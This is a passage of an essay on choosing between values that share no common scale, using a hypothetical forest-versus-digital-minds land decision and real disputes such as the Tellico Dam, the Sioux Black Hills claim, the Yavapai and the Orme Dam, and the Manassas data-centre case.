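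Musk has promised a first launch in late 2027, but the licence requires only one working satellite by November 2033 and 100,000 by November 2035. Even 100,000 would power 25 million minds, an eighth of what the forest site could run. So the official can't rely on the satellites yet. But the chance that they will work strengthens the earlier case for waiting, because she could still clear the forest in 2035 if they failed.

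### Four options for the land

Degraded land, such as worn-out pasture, is available sooner. Suppose the official has these four options, with invented figures:

| Option | Minds | Species lost | Burial ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear the forest | 200 million | 40 | Lost |
| B: leave everything alone | None | None | Kept |
| C: use degraded land | 120 million | 2 | Kept |
| D: clear half the forest | 100 million | 15 | Kept |

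She can immediately drop D, which clears half the forest. C runs more minds, loses fewer species and keeps the burial ground, so no exchange rate could make D the better choice, even though it may look like the natural compromise between A and B.

The fixed limits come next. If the families have a right to the graves and refuse to give it up, that rules out option A, however many minds it would run.

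She should then check whether a limit has removed the option that beat D. If every limit is a minimum standard for something in the table, this can't happen, because C does at least as well as D on everything listed and so meets every standard D meets. But a limit might concern something the table leaves out. If herders own the pasture and refuse to sell it, for example, C is unavailable and she has to consider D again.

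If C survives, she still has to compare it with B. C runs 120 million more minds than B and loses two more species, so it is better if a species counts for less than 60 million minds. If the families consented to A, she would also have to compare C with A, which runs 80 million more minds than C and loses 38 more species. Ignoring the burial ground, C is better than A if a species counts for more than about 2.1 million minds (80 million divided by 38).

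Someone who thinks a species is worth 5 million minds and someone who thinks it is worth 50 million should therefore both choose C, so the official doesn't need to settle their argument. Some people, though, will think that even 2.1 million good lives are far too many to give up for one species.

Counting the burial ground strengthens the case for C. If the graves are worth at least as much as 80 million minds, C is at least as good as A even for someone who places no value on species.

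The range is wide because C is an unusually good compromise. If the degraded land could run only 10 million minds, C would beat B only when a species counted for less than 5 million minds, and would beat A only when a species counted for more than 5 million. Without the burial ground, no rate would then make C the best option.

The number of minds is also much less certain than it looks in the table. On Carlsmith's high estimate of the computing a mind needs, every figure in the minds column is a hundred times smaller, and C is best only if a species counts for between about 21,000 and 600,000 minds. On his low estimate, the range is about 210 million to 6 billion. For an official who values a species at 5 million minds, the answer may therefore depend more on neuroscience than on ethics. She would choose C on the central estimate, B on the high one and, if she ignored the graves, A on the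 low one.

### When two options remain

Suppose the official can say only that a species is worth between 10 million and 100 million minds. C beats A throughout that range but beats B only in the lower part, so she can rule out A but can't rank B and C.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen points out that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging the options. He distinguishes optimising, which means choosing something at least as good as every alternative, from maximising, which means choosing something that isn't worse than any alternative. The official can't optimise, because she can't say that either B or C is at least as good as the other. But she can maximise by choosing either one.

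The less precise her judgements are, the less Sen's rule helps her choose. If she thought a species might be worth anything from 1 million to 100 million minds, and left the graves out of the comparison, the rule would permit A, B and C.

The rule is too lenient for Chang, who holds that any justified choice requires a comparison of the options, a view she calls comparativism. Raz replies that someone with good reasons for each of two options acts on good reasons whichever she chooses. That seems right for an official who can't postpone the decision, since under comparativism she couldn't justify any choice. Chang's demand is still useful beforehand, because it gives the official a reason to keep looking for a comparison instead of quickly declaring the two sides incomparable.

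Some philosophers reject both rules and hold that an option may just be good enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The official might decide that any plan is good enough if it runs at least 100 million minds and loses at most five species. She could then choose C without claiming that it is better than B, but she would have to defend those two numbers.

### Weak comparability and outranking

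Economists who study the environment have developed methods for choosing between options that share no common scale of value. *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill, 1998) distinguishes two views about conflicting values. Strong comparability holds that a single term such as "better" ranks all the options. Weak comparability holds that some conflicts between values can't be reduced to one ranking, but that people can still choose rationally by using practical judgement.

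The idea of choosing without a common scale has been traced to the philosopher Otto Neurath, who in 1919 imagined two factories with the same output. One uses 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, the other 300 workers and 40 tons. In a market, prices determine which is cheaper. Neurath thought a planner would also have to consider whether solar heat might replace coal, and whether people would freeze in the future if this generation burned too much. He saw no way to reduce all these considerations to one unit.

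Friedrich Hayek objected that a planner without a unit of value couldn't use resources rationally. His objection applies more strongly to an official assessing 5,000 sites than to one assessing a single forest, because judging each site separately is slow and different officials will make inconsistent decisions.

Martinez-Alier and colleagues recommend starting with a table of options and criteria, like the one above. They then ask how far a gain on one criterion may compensate for a loss on another. Cost-benefit analysis allows full compensation, so enough minds can make up for the loss of any number of species. Other methods restrict compensation, for example with a "veto threshold", which stops an option from winning if it does too badly on one criterion.

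Outranking methods work this way. The French mathematician Bernard Roy published the first of them, ELECTRE, in 1968. A simplified version for the four options has five steps:

1. Give each criterion some votes. Here, minds, species and the burial ground get one vote each.
2. Compare the options in pairs. An option gets a criterion's vote if it does at least as well as the other on that criterion, so in a tie both get it.
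3. Set the number of votes needed to outrank another option, here two out of three.
4. Set the vetoes. Here, an option can't outrank another if it runs over 100 million fewer minds, loses over 20 more species, or loses a burial ground that the other would keep.
5. Keep the options that no other option outranks.

C outranks A because it gets the votes on species and the burial ground, and its shortfall of 80 million minds is too small for a veto. C also outranks B, with the votes on minds and the burial ground, where they tie and both get the vote. B gets two votes against C as well, on species and the burial ground, but it runs 120 million fewer minds, so the veto stops it from outranking C. C gets all three votes against D and is the only option left.

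The method can leave a pair unranked. A gets only one vote against B, while B gets two against A but falls 200 million minds short, so neither outranks the other. This result fits someone torn between clearing the whole forest and running no minds at all.

But the size of a difference has no effect until it is large enough for a veto. If another plan saved one of the two species that C loses but ran only 60 million minds, it and C would outrank each other, as if one species were a fair exchange for 60 million minds. The result also depends heavily on where the vetoes are set. If the official lowered the veto on minds from 100 million to 50 million, C would no longer outrank A, and both would remain as options.

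So outranking still requires judgement. Martinez-Alier and colleagues don't believe that an algorithm can solve such problems. They cite Roy's view that a mathematical model can't by itself show whether a decision is good, because the decision's quality also depends on how people reached it.

### Less forest and fewer minds

Sen's rule also allows losing swaps like the earlier one that left the official with a smaller forest and nothing in return. Suppose she revises a regional plan every year before anyone builds anything, and can't rank any plan against the next:

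| Plan | Forest kept | Minds |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 square kilometres | 100 million |
| Second year | 5,000 square kilometres | 200 million |
| Third year | 9,900 square kilometres | 99 million |

Sen's rule permits each revision if she compares the new plan only with the current one. Yet the third plan has less forest and fewer minds than the first. She would pay a consultant to restore the first plan, and could then repeat the cycle. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe a similar cycle in which someone pays ten cents each time.

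The status quo rule would stop her at the first plan, but it favours whoever was there first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different reply from Broome. When she chose the second plan over the first, she also implicitly chose it over anything worse than the first. The third plan is worse than the first, so to accept it she must repudiate her earlier decision. Broome doesn't think she is irrational if she changes her mind and ends up worse off. He thinks her position is puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at once.

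This works better for a person than for a government. Each new official can sincerely reject her predecessor's choices, and after three elections the region may have less forest and fewer minds, even though each official acted consistently.

Chang replies that choosing can create reasons. When options are on a par, the reasons the official already has don't settle the choice, but she can commit herself to one option and so give herself a new reason to stick with it. This is plausible for a career, which goes better if the person is devoted to it. It is less clear that an official can create a reason for her successors, or for the digital minds, by committing herself. She would probably need to put the commitment into law, for example by protecting the chosen forest for fifty years.

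She also needs to look ahead. Suppose she accepts a plan for 10,000 square kilometres of forest and 100 million minds this year, but would have been offered the same forest with 110 million minds if she had rejected it. A rule against accepting anything worse than what she has already turned down wouldn't prevent this mistake. *Why Not Subagents* discusses such a rule and makes the general point that an agent with incomplete preferences has to consider later choices to avoid some losing strategies.

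### Gambling between unranked outcomes

Most decisions about the land involve risk, which causes another difficulty. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) starts from choices that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle, like the one between Raz's two careers. Its puzzle about two boxes can be adapted to the forest.

An official must choose between two sealed envelopes, each containing a binding order for the same land. One order keeps the forest and the other clears it for 200 million minds. A coin toss decided which order went in which envelope. The right-hand envelope also contains an order to restore a small meadow somewhere else. The official can't rank the forest against the minds, and adding the meadow to either option doesn't change that. Must she take the right-hand envelope?

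It seems obvious that she must choose the right-hand envelope, because both envelopes give her an even chance of the forest or the minds, and only the right-hand one adds a meadow. But if she could see inside, she would find either the forest and a meadow on the right and the minds on the left, or the minds and a meadow on the right and the forest on the left. She would not prefer the right-hand envelope in either case. It is unclear why she should prefer it now, if she already knows that she wouldn't prefer it with full information.

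Bales and colleagues conclude that she may take either envelope. On their principle, a choice is permissible if its result would be no worse than the alternative's however things turned out. Hare leans towards saying she must take the right-hand envelope. On his approach, she considers every way of completing her ranking of the forest and the minds, and a choice is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one completed ranking. The left-hand envelope fails this test because the meadow gives the right-hand one a higher expected value on every completed ranking.

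Bales and colleagues object that Hare's requirement disappears if the odds change. If the forest went in the right-hand envelope only when a die landed on six, Hare would allow choosing either envelope, despite the meadow. But this seems right, since the left-hand envelope would then offer a five-in-six chance of keeping the forest.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give an argument for taking the meadow. In the forest version, it uses a third outcome, a poisoned wasteland with no minds, which is worse than either of the others in every way. Since the forest clearly beats the wasteland, it shouldn't matter which of two equally likely results of a lottery brings the forest and which the wasteland. The same goes for the minds and the wasteland. Now imagine a wheel with three equal sections, and exchange two outcomes at a time:

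| Wheel | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Forest | Minds | Wasteland |
| Exchange forest and wasteland | Wasteland | Minds | Forest |
| Exchange minds and wasteland | Minds | Wasteland | Forest |
| Exchange forest and wasteland | Minds | Forest | Wasteland |

None of these exchanges should matter to her, so she should be indifferent between the first wheel and the last, which differ only in that the forest and the minds have changed places. It therefore shouldn't matter which envelope contains the forest, and she should take the one with the meadow.

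The argument assumes that indifference carries over from each step to the next, and that she can ignore a section of the wheel where two lotteries give the same result. Someone could reject these assumptions, but both are more plausible than the claim that she may pass up a free meadow.

Francis and Gustafsson also show that someone can reasonably prefer a sure thing to a gamble without preferring it to either of the gamble's outcomes. Suppose supporters of A and B are deadlocked and propose to toss a coin. On average, the toss would yield 100 million minds and lose 20 species, with an even chance of losing the burial ground. C would certainly yield 120 million minds, lose two species and keep the burial ground. An official who values minds and species in proportion to their number should choose C over the coin toss, even if she can't rank C against A or against B.

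### Who sets the limits?

Whoever sets the limits can often decide the result, using limits that would each sound reasonable in a planning document. Requiring at least 150 million minds leaves only A, while forbidding the loss of any species leaves only B. Even D can win if someone rules out building on pasture, protects the burial ground and requires at least 50 million minds.

The choice of criteria can have the same effect. Suppose the official splits "species" into plants and animals, and C loses one of each. C now gets only two of four votes against B. If she still requires two thirds, C no longer outranks B, although nothing about the land has changed. A developer could favor A in the same way by giving separate votes to the number of minds, the years they would live and the jobs created by building their servers.

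Leaving an option out is even simpler. A company that owns the forest but no pasture may present only A and B, and the official will then spend months on a trade that C would have made unnecessary.

She can make such manipulation harder by publishing the limits and criteria before anyone submits a plan, asking someone other than the developer to search for alternatives, and checking whether small changes to the numbers would change which plan wins. She should also apply the same limits to farms and hospitals, or explain why she doesn't.

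The question of who should have a say is still open. Martinez-Alier and colleagues argue that any definition of value reflects a decision about what is important, and that others with a stake may define it differently. They want ordinary citizens to take part alongside experts. But they were writing about humans, and a citizens' panel could include the families without including any digital minds. Such a panel might well limit species losses without ever considering a minimum for digital minds.

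Giving each digital mind a vote would let whoever owned the most servers create the most voters. The company that runs the minds would also be a poor representative, since it profits from every additional hectare. An independent advocate who could propose limits and options but not impose them might do better. Existing minds could tell their advocate what they want, as long as their owner couldn't train them to ask for more land.

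Minds that never come to exist because a limit is too strict can't complain about it, but families who lose their graves will complain for decades. An official who responds only to complaints will therefore tend to favor strict limits, even if she has no preference for humans.

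## Laws and peoples that refused a price, and what followed

A fixed limit is only useful if people keep to it once it becomes expensive. In four American disputes, a law, two Native peoples and a group of neighbours stood in the way of a trade that someone else wanted. Only one involved compute. The disputes show where a refusal can fail, but they are not a representative sample, because refusals that fail quietly seldom attract lawyers or historians.

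### A dam and a three-inch fish

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a corporation owned by the US government, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. The TVA wanted to attract development to the shoreline, control floods and generate enough electricity to heat 20,000 homes. The reservoir would cover 16,500 acres (67 square kilometres), much of it good farmland. The sites of old Cherokee towns, including Echota, once the Cherokees' sacred capital, were nearby.

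In 1973 the zoologist David Etnier discovered the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the river. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act a few months later. In 1975 the Interior Secretary listed the fish as endangered because it seemed to live only in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. Conservationists and local people sued to stop the dam.

In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to stop the Tellico Dam, which was almost finished. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost". A trial court had found that abandoning the dam would waste some $53 million, a figure the dam's opponents disputed. Burger wrote that Congress viewed the value of endangered species as "incalculable", and that courts had no authority to make "such fine utilitarian calculations".

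Burger took "incalculable" from a House committee report, and the committee's reasons were practical. It argued that an unstudied plant might contain a cure for cancer and that "sheer self-interest" called for caution. The committee meant that nobody yet knew what a species was worth to humans, not that species and money have no common unit. That is closer to Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting than to anything in Raz.

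Burger refused to weigh the snail darter against the money because he held that the choice belonged to Congress. Congress had put endangered species ahead of the ordinary work of federal agencies, a form of lexical priority, and judges had to enforce that ranking even if they disagreed with it or thought the fish worthless.

Less than five months later, Congress changed the ranking by creating the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials that can exempt a project from the Act. It was soon nicknamed the God Squad. Mondaq's *Interior Secretary Convenes Endangered Species Committee (Aka "God Squad")* (2026) lists the ordinary tests for an exemption. The project must have no reasonable alternative, and its benefits must clearly outweigh those of any course that would spare the species. It must also be in the public interest and matter to a whole region or the nation, and nobody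 may have made an irreversible commitment of resources to it in the meantime.

Under these tests, the committee first considers whether anyone can avoid the trade, as an official with no common scale should. It doesn't have to price the species, but the word "clearly" leaves it to judge how much extra benefit would justify an extinction, so it still has to compare the two.

In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico but granted a conditional exemption to the Grayrocks project in Wyoming, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979). The committee made the calculation that the court had declined to make, and the result favoured protecting the fish. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist and a member of the committee, pointed out that the dam's benefits wouldn't cover even the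 cost of finishing it.

The dam's supporters then bypassed the committee. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee added an exemption for Tellico to a spending bill, according to TVA's history of the dispute. The Senate accepted the exemption 48 to 44, according to *Endangered Species* (1979), a voting record kept by the environmental campaign group LCV. President Carter signed the bill, although his administration had opposed the exemption. TVA closed the dam's gates that November.

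The fish survived because biologists had moved some of them to other rivers. EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter* notes that the government later reclassified the species from endangered to threatened, and in 2022 it took the snail darter off the list. Campaigners who cared about the whole valley had relied on the fish because it was the only thing there that the law did not allow to be traded away. But the fish could be moved, and the reservoir covered the farmland and the Cherokee sites, which the Act had never protected.

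The committee has rarely met. On 31 March 2026 it convened for the first time in 30 years and unanimously exempted oil and gas work in the Gulf of Mexico from the Endangered Species Act. It used a separate clause that requires an exemption if the defence secretary finds one necessary for national security. Pete Hegseth, who holds that post, made the finding and argued that lawsuits under the Act threatened the country's energy supply. Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* reports that a conservation group failed to get a court to stop the meeting. According to Mondaq's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil And Gas Operations*, this is the first exemption the committee has granted on national security grounds, and environmental groups have since sued over it.

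The ordinary procedure makes an exemption hard to get, but under the security clause one official's finding can replace that procedure, and the committee doesn't have to compare the oil with any alternative or species. The administration has also proposed rules that would make it easier to consider economic costs when deciding how to protect a species, according to National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026).

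### Money the Sioux will not collect

An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux nations. Prospectors found gold there, and in 1877 Congress took the land. In 1980 the Supreme Court agreed that the government owed the Sioux compensation. According to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, the sum consisted of $17.1 million for the land's value in 1877 and $88 million in interest at 5%.

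It calls this compound interest, but the numbers only fit simple interest, since 5% of $17.1 million a year for 103 years is $88 million. Compound interest would have brought the total price of the Black Hills to about $2.6 billion, about 25 times the total with simple interest.

The Sioux have never taken the money. As PBS (2011) reported, the tribes hold that the land was never for sale at any price and that accepting payment would amount to selling it. The refusal is unusual because the government took the land a century before it offered the money, so refusing can only withhold the tribes' consent to the taking, not prevent it.

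The government invested the award money, and nobody outside it can say reliably how much the fund now holds. *Sioux Nation refuses payout for stolen land* (Giago, 2022) records two awards, about $106 million for the Black Hills and $40 million for land to the east, and puts the Black Hills award at $757 million with interest. PBS had already reported in 2011 that the fund was well over $1 billion, and Teaching American History gives more than $2 billion without a source. Some of these figures may combine the two awards.

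The Oglala Sioux would rather keep the balance private. The journalist Talli Nauman reports that after a CNN reporter asked the Interior Department for it, the tribe's treasurer swore in an affidavit that it had never been disclosed to the public. Nauman calls the figure of over $1 billion speculation. The tribe argued that publishing the amount would lead other parties to bargain harder with the tribe and would help people press for a payout. A people that has refused an offer can still come under pressure if the amount is widely known.

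That pressure also comes from some of the Sioux, who are among the poorest people in the country. In 2009, 19 members of eight tribes brought a suit that might have forced the tribes to accept the money, but a judge dismissed it in 2011 (Red Lodge, 2011, *Lawsuit over Black Hills trust fund dismissed*). If 100,000 people shared a billion-dollar fund, each would get a one-time payment of $10,000, which would mean a great deal to a poor family. When a whole people refuses the money, the members who would have accepted it are bound by that refusal too.

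The tribes have refused the money for 46 years and have not regained the land. A federal appeals court ruled in 1981 that money was the only remedy available under the law. Much of the land still belongs to the federal government, which loses little by waiting. The Oglala president, Frank Star Comes Out, told Nauman that his people would never sell the Black Hills, but he thinks the tribes would welcome talks about resolving the claim another way.

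In 2012, several Sioux tribes also bought back 1,900 acres of the land, including the sacred site Pe' Sla, for about $9 million. Raz thought that someone who won't sell a friend won't buy one either, but these tribes bought some of the land they had refused to sell. This suggests that they consider the land better than the money, as Chang would expect, rather than incomparable with it. The purchase isn't conclusive evidence, because a family can pay a ransom without agreeing that its child has a price.

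### The valley the Yavapai kept

The sociologist Wendy Nelson Espeland studied another refusal in *The Struggle for Water* (1998). The Bureau of Reclamation, which builds federal dams in the American West, planned the Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet, near Phoenix. The dam would have stored water for Arizona's growing cities and protected Phoenix from floods, but it would also have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation and forced out the few hundred Yavapai who lived there. The government offered to buy the land, and in 1976 the Yavapai voted 144 to 57 against selling.

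Espeland found that the Bureau's staff disagreed about how to decide. Older engineers had worked towards the dam for years and were attached to it for its own sake. A younger group, hired after a new law required agencies to study environmental effects and consider alternatives, wanted to compare several plans on many criteria. They scored each plan on water, flood control, cost, damage to nature and harm to people, including the harm of moving the Yavapai. They also asked members of the public how much weight to give each criterion.

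The planners gained a good deal from this comparison. The engineers could no longer treat Orme as the obvious answer, and the suffering of people who had been easy to ignore now counted officially against it. The comparison also showed that dams elsewhere could do much of what Orme would do. An official who had declared the valley priceless might never have looked for them.

The Yavapai objected to any comparison of their land with flood control, and some of them likened selling the land to selling their mother. The planners could give relocation a terrible score, but on a single scale, enough flood control would still make up for it. According to Espeland, the Yavapai understood themselves as people who would not make such a trade, so the method misdescribed them however generously it scored their losses. Their position closely resembles Raz's account of friendship, except that the Yavapai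 faced an actual offer.

In September 1981, Yavapai people marched for three days to the state capitol in Phoenix. That November the Interior Secretary, James Watt, dropped the proposed Orme Dam in favour of a plan that used other dams. The tribe still holds the land and celebrates the decision every year.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the refusal and how much to the planners' comparison. The refusal made the dam harder to support politically, and the comparison gave Watt an alternative. The replacement plan brought another trade-off, because one part of it, Cliff Dam, threatened bald eagle nests. Its supporters abandoned Cliff Dam in 1987.

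### Server halls beside a battlefield

The real dispute closest to the forest case took place in Virginia. Two companies, QTS and Compass Datacenters, wanted to build the world's largest data-centre campus, the Digital Gateway, beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. The park preserves the site of the first major battle of the American Civil War, in which nearly 900 people died.

The land covered 1,760 acres, or about seven square kilometres, in three adjoining areas that the county rezoned from farming to data centres. The companies could have built as many as 37 data centres there, some of them 85 feet tall. News reports, including *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center* (Soisson, 2026), usually give about 2,100 acres, which seems to be the size of the wider planning area.

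If solar panels covered those seven square kilometres, they would power only about 140,000 minds at the yield calculated for the forest. The campus would have drawn far more power than those panels could supply from the grid, through 14 substations. Large server halls don't need to stand on the land that supplies their energy, so the companies needed this particular place less than a developer who wanted the forest's sunlight would.

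Landowners themselves took the idea for the data center project to Prince William County's elected supervisors in late 2020, and nearly 100 residents signed sale agreements, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). Supporters promised the county up to $460 million a year in revenue, according to Potomac Local News' *Judge Sides with Residents, Voids Prince William Digital Gateway Rezoning—for Now* (2025).

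Elizabeth Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation argued that the data centers would permanently damage the experience of visiting the battlefield and use too much water and electricity (Hausman, *Court blocks construction of 37 data centers beside historic battlefield in Manassas*, 2026). A national parks group feared they would set a precedent for heavy industry beside other parks, and urged the companies to find an alternative that would spare the site (Mountain Media News, *Va. Court of Appeals stops major data center development in Prince William*).

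The county's planning staff and its planning commission both advised the supervisors to reject the project. After a 27-hour meeting in December 2023, the supervisors approved it by four votes to three.

The project failed because the county didn't advertise the hearing properly. Virginia law required the county to advertise it twice beforehand and to tell people where they could read the proposals. A county clerk didn't confirm the first advertisement with the Washington Post, so it never ran. The county hurriedly placed three more, but two appeared before the public could see the proposed ordinances. A judge declared the rezonings void in August 2025. Judge Stuart Raphael (2026) upheld that ruling for the state's Court of Appeals on 31 March 2026 in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley*, writing that it was not the court's place to take sides in the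 debate about data centres.

The decision didn't depend on the battlefield's value. To bring the case, the plaintiffs had to live near the site and show a harm that the general public wouldn't suffer. One feared that the noise would distress her autistic son, another that it would upset his polo horses, and a third kept 25 beehives. Someone who reveres the battlefield but lives 200 miles away would have failed this test, so the people who protected it were mainly defending their homes.

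The county then gave up its appeal, after spending more than $1.7 million on the litigation, and Compass withdrew, according to InsideNoVa's *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project* (2026). QTS dropped the last appeal in July (Potomac Local News, *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project*, 2026). At the end of November 2026 the rezonings were still void, but no rule protected the battlefield from another project. The county's 2022 plan, which favours data centres on the land, was still in force, and the Royal Examiner points out that the ruling lets the county start again if it gives proper notice.

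### Owners and admirers

The people who refuse a price aren't always the ones who lose money by it. The Yavapai and the Sioux turned down money offered to them, so the loss was their own. At Manassas, the owners lost a sale because of opponents who mostly didn't own the fields they wanted to keep. The sales depended on the outcome of the litigation, so most of the land will probably stay with its original owners, according to FOX 5 DC's *VA appeals court blocks Prince William 'Digital Gateway' data center project*. Mary Ann Ghadban, who had helped bring her neighbours into the deal, is suing QTS.

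A refusal is better evidence of how much people value a place when they bear the loss themselves, and someone who calls a neighbour's field priceless loses very little. The campaigners at Manassas may still have been right, since a battlefield may matter to a whole country and the buildings would have harmed people who had sold nothing. But if the public wants private owners to keep their land as it is, it may owe them compensation, and somebody then has to set the kind of price that the refusal was meant to avoid.

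In the forest case, the families who refuse to sell their graves are like the Yavapai. City dwellers who want to keep a forest that its village owners would gladly sell are like the Manassas campaigners. An official should ask the city dwellers what they would contribute.

Legal protection can also cover too little. The Endangered Species Act protected a fish but not a sacred town, and Virginia's notice rules protected the public's right to read a proposal but not the battlefield. If the official wants to protect the burial ground, she should write a rule about the burial ground itself, because if she relies on a rare beetle that lives there, a developer may offer to move the beetle.

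### What made the other side give way

Tellico gives some support to the idea that an absolute refusal needs an exemption procedure to survive, since Congress weakened the Act within months of learning how much it could cost, but these cases don't prove it. The new procedure didn't save the river, because powerful people disliked the committee's decision and bypassed it. The procedure may have helped save the rest of the Act, which still protects many other species, though nobody can know what Congress would have done without it.

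The Sioux and Yavapai refusals lasted without any such procedure. Whether the other side still needed something seems to matter more than how absolute the refusal was. The Bureau didn't yet have the Yavapai's land, and it had other places to build. The companies in Virginia didn't yet have their permits, and every year in court cost them money. The government already had the Black Hills, so the Sioux could withhold only their consent, and their refusal lasted partly because the government didn't need to overcome it.

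A refusal therefore worked best as a bargaining position before the land had changed hands, when delay was expensive for the other side and it had an alternative. At Orme, it also helped that the Yavapai would not have settled for more money. They got a different plan, but if they had been willing to discuss a figure, they might only have got a better price under the old one. In the experiments on peace deals, too, adding money was less effective than giving up something sacred in return.

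None of this shows that the refusals were right, because delay and political pressure would work just as well to defend something not worth protecting.

### Nobody needed the land to stay alive

In all four disputes, the other side wanted something it could get elsewhere or do without. TVA wanted development and electricity, the companies wanted server halls, and the government already had the Black Hills. The Orme Dam dispute came closest to having lives at stake, because floods had killed people around Phoenix and the dam would have reduced the danger. But other dams could do that too, so the Yavapai never had to say whether they would keep the valley if strangers would otherwise drown.

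Existing digital minds about to lose their only power supply would be in a much worse position than any of these claimants. The Yavapai's success wouldn't show that the official could justify refusing those minds. Minds that don't exist yet are less like drowning strangers, but they aren't much like QTS either, because QTS can build in another county.

Delay would also affect existing minds differently than it affected the companies behind the Digital Gateway, which lost money when opponents held up the project for years. Without power, those minds might at best survive as stored files until the court case ended, and any that nobody could restart would be dead before the first appeal. A mind waiting for a server to run on would also have difficulty bringing its own case, because Virginia's test for a challenge like the one at Manassas requires a plaintiff to own or occupy property near the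 site.
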